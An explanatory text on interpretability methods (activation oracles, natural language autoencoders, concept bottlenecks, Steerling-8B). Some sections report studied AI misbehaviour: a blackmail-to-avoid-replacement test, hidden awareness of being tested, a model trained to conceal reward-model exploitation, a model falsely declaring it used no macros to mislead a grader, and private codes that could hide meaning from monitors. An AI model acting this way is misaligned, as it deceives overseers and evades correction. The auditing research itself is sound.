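Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure is about explaining how a model works and Cammarata's is about describing what its parts respond to. A list of active neurons, like a list of words from the Jacobian lens, doesn't show how its items combine. Cammarata concedes that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. They could matter a great deal to a supervisor, since a model planning to deceive someone might activate many of the same neurons as a model summarising a novel about a deceiver.

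## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can express what a list of active neurons or words leaves out, such as who is deceiving whom. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to take in another model's activations and describe them in prose. A sentence contains more claims than a single word, so it can be wrong in more ways.

### Activation oracles

An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a target model that plays the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it. The oracle received the target's activations and named both the word and the target's goal.

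The oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, a program adds the target's activation *h* to the oracle's own activation *r* at each placeholder:

*r* ← *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *h*/‖*h*‖

The oracle receives only the direction of *h*, rescaled to a length that its later layers can handle. Steering uses the same addition, but here the purpose is to describe the vector.

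Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, each pairing activations with a question and its known answer. Some questions were about a system prompt that the oracle could not see. Others asked for a yes-or-no classification of labeled text, or for the words just before or after the activation. Nobody has comparable labels for a model's hidden goals, so an auditor who asks about them is relying on the oracle to generalise from questions about text. An oracle may also fail to report something the activation contains, so the absence of a concept from its answer is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines this failure.

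### A round trip through English

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another model can turn it back into the activation. A **natural language autoencoder** works in four steps:

1. The target processes some text, and a program records its activation *h* at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
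2. The **verbalizer**, a copy of the target, receives *h* where a token's embedding would normally go and writes a few short snippets about it.
3. The **reconstructor**, a second copy cut off after the same layer, reads only the snippets and produces an estimate *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

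The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, where *h̄* is the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their mean is (0, 0), and the squared distance from each to the mean is 1. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), the squared error for each is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4, and the score is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

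The squared error doesn't reward truth or even readable English. When training started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled as the score rose. The researchers solved this with a warm start, using summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed from the text of a passage what a language model would be thinking at its end. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this style, and the score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports 0.712 for Anthropic's public versions on held-out text.

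### Editing a plan and tracing a fault

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations are related to the model's behaviour by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When this addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the model switched to the intended rhyme about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

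This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second edit is harder to explain that way. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the resulting vector increased odd answers more effectively than a random vector did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

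The explanations have also led researchers to faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples. The verbalizer had produced its explanations without being asked a question. An oracle asked about Russian might also have confirmed the suspicion, but the question itself could have suggested the answer.

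### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test a model's safety by putting it in invented situations, and the results mean less if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In a run where it declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, one explanation of the model's activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

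Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often a model was aware of being tested by explaining the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and having another model look for signs of that awareness. A single sign was enough to count the whole response. This method found awareness in 16 percent of responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 percent in ordinary use of Claude.

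The comparison with ordinary use is essential because a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would mark about 5 percent of responses, given 50 explanations per response. The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens out of thousands seldom included the relevant passage. Even tokens next to an open reference to the test had explanations that didn't mention it.

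Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests. Adding a concept vector for being tested raised this measure in all six tests they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

### An audit with a known answer

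Auditors can check their findings against a known answer when a model has been deliberately trained to hide something. Researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in the reward models used to train AI systems. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents said reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its habits exploited such flaws.

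When agents had no access to the training data, those with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15 percent of the time. Those without it won less than 3 percent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder's explanations helped agents connect the habits to one motive, but did little to help them find more habits.

This is an improvement on a hard task, though the agents still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the secret, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights instead of the activation. The results also depended on the choice of layer, since autoencoders for a later layer produced text that named individual habits but never mentioned reward models.

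### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false sentence

The explanations often contain invented details. In the rabbit example, one included a supposed quotation about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another contained the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about particulars, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Removing a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

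A reader can catch a false claim about the prompt by looking at the prompt. There is no such check for a claim about the model's purpose. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score can't provide one either. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first lists words that accompany the activation, such as "sorry", and the second gives its purpose, which is to break bad news gently. Their argument runs as follows:

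1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor has to know which activation it is.
2. The first part of the explanation may be enough to identify it.
3. The second part then earns credit only if its wording moves the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.
4. So a false account of the activation's purpose can score as well as a true one.

They compare this to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to find him but doesn't establish what he did that night.

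Šekrst and Geld accept that the content of the explanation predicted behaviour in the rabbit and reward edits, but they point out that the evidence for this came from steering, not from the score. They find the evidence on test awareness less convincing, because a state that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would rise and fall under all three manipulations just as a belief about being tested would.

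The original results give Šekrst and Geld some support. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can respond to the topic of testing when the model is not being tested. But Šekrst and Geld go too far in suggesting that such hidden states can't be checked independently. When researchers subtracted a vector for being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, misaligned behaviour increased. The experiment doesn't prove that the model held a belief, but it shows, without relying on a verbalizer's account, that a state linked to testing affects how the model behaves.

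### Guessing the text

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything new. The verbalizer or oracle might recover the nearby text from the activation and then comment on that text, as any reader could. This is known as **text inversion**. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for it by training a model to reconstruct the input from activations, then answering the questions from the reconstruction alone. On half the tasks, this did as well as describing the activations directly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also gives text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

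Text inversion can't fully account for the explanations. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used copies of four models. Each copy had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave the copies of each model identical prompts that contained none of these words. A copy's own secret word appeared in the explanations at 12 to 25 percent of positions, while another copy's secret word appeared at no more than 2.8 percent. Because the prompts were identical, the difference had to come from the activations.

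Similarly, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at working out a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. This held for almost every wording of the question.

### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could come to use a word in a sense that nobody else shares. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect this. Let σ be any reversible rule for rewriting text, such as exchanging "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer (*V*) writes, and have the reconstructor (*R*) undo it before reading:

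(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*

The reconstructed activations are identical, and so is the score, but a supervisor would now read "honest" wherever the verbalizer used to write "deceptive".

Such codes can arise in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes, for which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the reconstruction largely stopped depending on the false wording but still depended on the true claims.

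The evidence from larger models is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly, which suggests that ordinary meaning carried most of the information. Denamganaï found no sign that private conventions helped the public autoencoder for one Qwen model, but some sign of them in the one for a Gemma model. Explanations that rely on ordinary meaning also need not be true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner warm-started an autoencoder on implausible statements. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version, although 99.3 percent of what it wrote was implausible.

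### How much a reader can recover

In July 2026 Dingeto measured how far a reconstruction depends on the specific claims in an explanation. He took 1,517 claims by the public Qwen autoencoder, changed one at a time to a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of the claims, although the explanations as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Paraphrasing hardly affected the score, while hiding the content words ruined it, so the reconstruction apparently depends mostly on the gist of an explanation.

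Denamganaï's experiment, from October, asks more directly what a supervisor could learn. For each of 96 conversations, a model wrote a short true account and up to eight rivals that changed one or two facts. Another language model read the autoencoder's explanation and picked the account that fitted it. Some lineups give away the answer, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversation and used that result as a floor:

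gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

This was (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or about 12 percent, for the Qwen model and about 25 percent for the Gemma model. With the transcript in place of the explanation, the gain was 92 to 100 percent. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account came from. Each explanation described a single activation near the end of a conversation. That activation may not contain every detail, and a linear probe on the same activations also recovered little, so some of the loss may occur before the verbalizer writes the explanation.

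A supervisor who has the transcript can already read what was said, so a second test matters more. In it, readers used the explanations to judge whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript alone does not show. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little from them about its effect.

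### Repairs

The simplest repair is to ask a narrower question. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on hidden-word games like Taboo. Each oracle first answered freely. The researchers then compared the probabilities it gave to 20 listed words, one of which was the secret:

| Target model | Correct in free text | Correct with listed words |
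|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

When the oracle answered in free text, most wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the correct answer. Asking the oracle for a numerical confidence was useless. One oracle gave 100 percent for both a right answer and a wrong one.

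An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list. The next best method was to sample 20 answers and count how many agreed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly put more trust in an autoencoder's claims when they recur at neighbouring tokens, and such claims were more often true in their tests. Checking for repetition helps to remove random errors, but not systematic errors the verbalizer learned in its warm start, because those recur too.

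Other repairs change the training. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved, but the explanations became vague when the judge was applied for longer. They also found that longer training can make an autoencoder worse for auditing. Its ability to reveal how a model solved mathematics problems peaked early, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the explanation to predict a distribution of possible activations instead of a single one. The ordinary reconstruction error can't distinguish between two explanations that imply the same average activation but different ranges around it. In three model families, their method kept the explanations useful while limiting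 the growth of unsupported details.

Dingeto's repair changes the target itself. While the target trains, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their error counts towards the target's own:

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × prediction loss

The target thus learns to keep those facts easy to decode. In the artificial scenes, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the verbalizer stated them correctly only about 45 percent of the time, up from almost never, though fresh probes did much better. Dingeto also had an adversary rewrite explanations to be false while still reconstructing the activations well. A probe distinguished the false explanations from the true ones with a score of 0.95 on this target and 0.51 on an ordinary one, where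 0.5 is chance.

This gives a supervisor a check that does not depend on the prose. But the developer has to choose the facts in advance and supply the right answers during training, the same limitation that activation oracles have. The check would be able to identify a document's language long before it could detect an intention to deceive.

### Reading one explanation

In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script declaring that it had not. Explanations of the model's activations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing about misleading one.

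Anyone can confirm from the script that the declaration is false. A careful user may conclude from the explanation that the activation probably has something to do with grading or concealment, and can be more confident if the theme recurs at nearby tokens. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the model added the variable to mislead anyone, since the verbalizer could have inferred a motive from the same script.

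To test the motive, the user could edit only the part of the explanation that states it, as Šekrst and Geld suggest. If changing "a grader will check this" to "nobody will check this" makes no difference to the reconstructed activation, the score does not support the claim. If it does, the user can steer the model with the resulting vector and see whether the false declaration disappears. They could also run the task with and without signs of a grader. An explanation that did not mention a grader would not have ruled out the motive, since the explanations in Denamganaï's test left out hints that had changed the answer.

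## Building named concepts into a model

Apart from Dingeto's repair, the methods described so far leave the trained network unchanged and look for named concepts in it. A developer can also choose the concepts first and train the network to use them.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the best-known design of this kind in 2020. A **concept bottleneck** is a layer of named concepts through which a model's prediction is meant to pass. One part of the network turns the input into a value for each concept, such as 0.9 for "pointed beak". A second part, often just a weighted sum, turns these values into an answer:

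input → concept values → prediction

Every training example needs labels for its concepts as well as its answer, and there are two losses. The concept loss measures how far the values are from the concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts: independently, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises

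total loss = λ × concept loss + task loss

If λ is 0, this is an ordinary network, and its concept values need not mean anything.

Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a red-winged blackbird. It has two concepts, "red wing" (*r*) and "pointed beak" (*b*), and answers yes if 4*r* + *b* − 2 is above zero. The bird is in shadow, so the model gives *r* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9. The score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.3, and the answer is no. A birdwatcher who can make out the red patch changes *r* to 1. The score becomes 4 + 0.9 − 2 = 2.9, and the answer becomes yes. The birdwatcher has corrected the answer without retraining the model, and can see from the sum that the low value of *r* caused the error.

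### When a value carries more than its name

All of this assumes that the predicted value for "red wing" contains only information about red wings. **Leakage** is information in a concept's predicted value that the concept's meaning does not account for.

Suppose that species A and species B both have red wings, and that the model gives "red wing" a value *r* of 0.61 for A and 0.64 for B. A reader would correctly take both values to mean "probably a red wing". But if the final step computes 100 × (*r* − 0.625), it gets −1.5 for A and +1.5 for B, so the model can tell the species apart by a feature they share. If a birdwatcher who is sure that a bird of species A has a red wing then accurately corrects 0.61 to 1, the score jumps to 37.5, and the model switches from the right answer, A, to a confident B.

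Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *C*ᵢ be the true label of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the model's value for it, and *Y* the right answer:

- **Task leakage:** *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*). The value reveals more about the answer than the true label does.
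- **Inter-concept leakage:** *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ). The value reveals more about another concept than the true label does.

If A and B are equally common, the true label "red wing" gives 0 bits of information about the species, because both have red wings. The model's value gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. Parisini and colleagues divide the difference between these two amounts by the total uncertainty about the answer, which is also 1 bit here, so the leakage score is 1, the highest possible.

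Accuracy tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, one with λ set to 0.1 and the other to 0.01. Both got nearly every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the true ones, the first model still answered correctly, but the second got only about a third of the answers right because it had relied on details that the true values did not contain.

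Raising λ reduced leakage in their experiments but never to zero. Leakage was greater in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the final step was too simple for the task. In both cases, the network can reduce its task loss by encoding the missing information in the values it has.

### Three remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1 and train the final step on the true labels. The values 0.61 and 0.64 both become 1, so they no longer distinguish the species. But this limits the model's accuracy to what its list of concepts allows. On the CUB bird photographs, a final step trained on true labels got 84 percent right when a large share of the concepts was missing, and nearly 100 percent with the full list.

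A second remedy limits the information in each value. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss requires each value to predict its concept but does not stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, a value could encode the whole input. They add a third loss that pulls each concept's raw score (before its conversion to a probability) towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score. Probabilities of 0.61 and 0.64 have raw scores only about 0.13 apart, so the noise would hide most of the difference.

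They deliberately withheld some of the information each task needed from the list of concepts, then measured how often the models answered correctly:

| Task | Ordinary bottleneck | Mild limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object in a drawn room (Shapes3D) | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Shape of an object on a robot arm (MPI3D) | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Type of object in small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
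| Bird species (CUB) | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animal class (AwA2) | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

In the first row, the concepts were the object's colour and size, which don't reveal its shape, yet the ordinary bottleneck always predicted the shape correctly. It must have been passing information about shape through the values labelled as colour and size. Under the strict limit, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing among the four shapes.

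On photographs, the remedy reduced accuracy less but also removed less information about the withheld attributes. In CIFAR-10, the values of the ordinary bottleneck resolved 18.5 percent of the uncertainty about these attributes, and the strict limit only reduced this to 17.6 percent. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult on varied data. But the milder limits made corrections more reliable than in an ordinary bottleneck, where correcting many concepts could increase the error.

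The third remedy is to add unlabeled values alongside the named ones to carry the remaining information. The final step can then use the bird's species without the model encoding it in the value for "red wing". This keeps accuracy high, but part of every answer now comes from the unlabeled values.

### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should accept this drawback. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people seldom give up accuracy for readability. So a useful model has to let through information that the list doesn't cover, and designers should control where it goes.

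On this account, leakage is "benign" if the unnamed part contains any information the answer depends on that the named concepts leave out, and if each concept's contribution is in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers given after the true labels have replaced all the concept values. This trains the final step to use the true labels whenever it gets them.

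The test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A leaky model with 500 additional unlabeled values identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for a strict bottleneck. The two detected the concepts about equally well, and correcting the leaky model's concepts still improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five values with the largest weights for each species. The leaky and strict models had 4.3 of the five in common on average, almost as many as two training runs of the strict model (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

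This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil the named concepts, but weaker evidence that the leaky model is as readable as the strict one. A model with five large weights can also have hundreds of small ones that together decide the answer, and the gain of 26 points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong, because a strict model's answer follows entirely from its concepts, even when the answer is mistaken. The concepts cannot explain the true species, but a supervisor checking the model needs to explain the model's answer.

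How much this matters depends on the use. In an app for identifying birds, 73 percent with a partial explanation is plainly better than 48 percent with a complete one. Parisini and colleagues describe a harder case, a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover, so the value for "tumour grade" may also encode the model's guess about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes that guess too. A separate channel for the guess, which Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding in future work, would keep the two apart, but the doctor still couldn't see why the model recommended the treatment.

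### Right answers from wrong concepts

A concept can also have the wrong meaning altogether while every answer is right. Researchers call this a **reasoning shortcut**. Suppose a network looks at photographs of two switches and must predict whether a lamp is on. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call exclusive-or. The developer builds in this rule and trains the network only on the state of the lamp. The network might learn to read "up" as "down" and "down" as "up":

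| Real switches | Lamp | Switches as the network reads them | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | off | down, down | off |
| up, down | on | down, up | on |
| down, up | on | up, down | on |
| down, down | off | up, up | off |

Every prediction is correct even though every concept is wrong, because (1 − *a*) ⊕ (1 − *b*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. More photographs with labels for the lamp would not help, since both readings fit them all equally well.

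The supervision needed to remove the ambiguity depends on each concept detector's input. If each detector receives only the part of the photograph showing its own switch, only the correct reading and the reversed one always predict the lamp correctly, and a single photograph labeled "left switch up" is enough to tell them apart. If both detectors receive the whole photograph, 16 readings always predict the lamp correctly. In one of them, the first concept is "up" whenever the lamp is on and the second is always "down". To rule out the 15 wrong readings, the developer needs labels for the left switch in all four combinations of switch positions, which also settle the right switch. A second task can also help. If a bell rings only when both switches are up, the reversed reading wrongly predicts a ring when both are down. This works only if the developer also fixes the rule for the bell, because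 a network that learns its own rule can adapt it to the reversed concepts.

Developers of concept bottlenecks usually supply concept labels for this reason, but labels from experts are expensive. Many newer systems get labels from vision-language models, which can judge whether a written description fits an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three such systems on three datasets. The automatic labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and the systems often reached the right answer through poor concepts. Task accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality, so a developer can't infer one from the other. The paper illustrates the problem with a model that detects a necktie where there is none and uses it to classify a celebrity as male.

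The right meaning also depends on who is reading. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) models the human reader mathematically as an outside observer with their own vocabulary. It defines **alignment** as a match between the machine's representation and the concepts this person understands, close enough for the two to communicate. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to most patients, so the same model can be aligned with one reader and not with another.

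Alignment requires more than disentanglement, the property that each machine variable encodes at most one of the factors that produced the input. If someone holds that factor fixed and changes all the others, the variable should stay the same. Leakage violates this condition, so Marconato and colleagues treat it as a failure of alignment. The reversed switches satisfy it because each value depends on only one switch, but someone who only read the names would still be wrong every time. A person who could flip the switches and watch the values would soon notice the reversal and swap the names.

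Labels for the concepts can determine what a value means, but they don't limit what other information the value carries. A developer who wants an aligned model has to deal with both the meaning and the extra information.

### Steerling-8B

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs applied these ideas to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

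The researchers first needed concepts for nearly everything people write about. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped its 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labeled the whole training corpus with these concepts. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well the names fitted typical words from the labeled passages. The concept names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The smaller model's labels scored lower. On new passages, a language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

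The labels apply to passages, while the model computes a value for each token. The concept loss therefore trains the model only to predict whether a concept occurs somewhere in the passage. If the concept's values at two tokens are 0.5 and 0.6, the passage's value is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The concept layer sits between the last layer of the transformer and the unembedding. It splits the final activation *h* into three parts:

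*h* = named + unnamed + remainder

The named part is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by a value between 0 and 1 for how active the concept is. The unnamed part has the same form, but it has about three times as many concepts, which the model learns during training and which have no labels. The remainder is what the other two parts don't capture. Because the unembedding is linear, each token's score is also the sum of contributions from these three parts, and a reader can calculate how much any concept added to it. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each token.

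Several losses shape this split. One trains the unnamed part to reproduce the part of the activation that the labeled concepts don't capture, and another penalises statistical overlap between the named and unnamed parts. The researchers also switched off the unnamed part at random during training so that the model would rely on it less.

### What the concept layer costs

The layer accounts for about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. The number of concepts stays fixed as the model grows, so the layer's share falls from 89 percent in a model with 10 million parameters to an expected 1 percent or less in the largest models.

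Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer limits models as they grow by training ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the layer adds a small, fixed offset to the scaling trends instead of a growing penalty. In both kinds of model, the loss fell somewhat faster with the layer as computing power increased. They attribute this to the smallest models starting out worse with the layer, because the long list of concepts takes up most of a very small model. Extrapolating from the small models, they predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

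Four measures of interpretability also improved with computing power: how well the model detects concepts, how little its named and unnamed parts overlap, how little its predictions depend on the remainder, and how well the tokens that a concept vector promotes fit the concept's name. On the last measure, a judge model gave Steerling-8B 3.77 out of 5. The overlap was smaller than forecast from computing power alone, but larger than forecast from computing power, model size and the amount of training text together.

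The full model's average scores on standard benchmarks were as follows:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of benchmarks. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B is about 10 percent below the average of its peers, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, it is about 26 percent below. This is a respectable result for a model with so little training, but the peers date from 2023 to early 2025, and they differ from Steerling-8B in data and design as well as in lacking a concept layer. The scaling experiments are better evidence of how the layer affects performance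 because they compare otherwise similar models.

### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876 before instruction training, which could easily give the impression that people can read 88 percent of a prediction. The formula counts named and unnamed concepts together:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Suppose the named part adds 7 points to a token's score, the unnamed part 1 and the remainder 1.1. The figure is then 8/9.1, or about 0.88. It would be the same if the named part added 1 point and the unnamed part 7. A figure of 0.88 therefore means that the remainder is small, but the named share could be almost anything between 0 and 88 percent. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because the model was noticeably less capable without it, and they note that leaving it out would raise the figure to 1 "by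 construction". The model could then have scored 100 percent even if most of its predictions came from concepts nobody had named.

The exact sum doesn't prove readability either. Since the remainder is whatever is left over, the three parts would add up to *h* even if the named part were nonsense. Madsen and colleagues recognise this danger, so they trained the model to keep the remainder small. But their training moves much of the remainder into the unnamed part, and people may have no words for some of the unnamed concepts.

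Leakage is still possible in the named part. Early in training, the researchers often replaced the model's concept values with the true labels, which can't carry extra information. By the end, the model used only its own values, where a difference as small as that between 0.61 and 0.64 can carry extra information. The penalty on overlap doesn't prevent this, because it compares the named part with the unnamed part and not with the meaning of the names.

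The layer's position further limits the claim. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found intermediate steps such as "spider" in the middle layers, well before the answer. Steerling-8B splits its activation only after the last layer, when an ordinary transformer has already done most of its computation. Its named concepts add to the score of every token, but they may not include the steps that led to the answer. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

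A more informative test would report the named share separately. Researchers could also remove both the unnamed part and the remainder, then measure what the model can do with the named concepts alone. If it still wrote sensible text and answered most questions, the claim that the model is readable would be much stronger. If it failed, the named concepts would be more like topic labels for a computation that happens mostly in the parts that were removed.

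## Rules that approximate a network and concepts without names

Developers can also leave a network as it is and build a second, readable system that behaves like it. Such a **surrogate** may be a decision tree, a program, an equation or a planning model. Researchers usually make one in four steps:

1. They run the network on many inputs and record what it does.
2. They describe each case in a vocabulary that people understand.
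3. A program fits the surrogate to these descriptions, so that it predicts the network's decision from the concepts.
4. They test the surrogate on new cases. The share of cases in which it matches the network is its agreement score.

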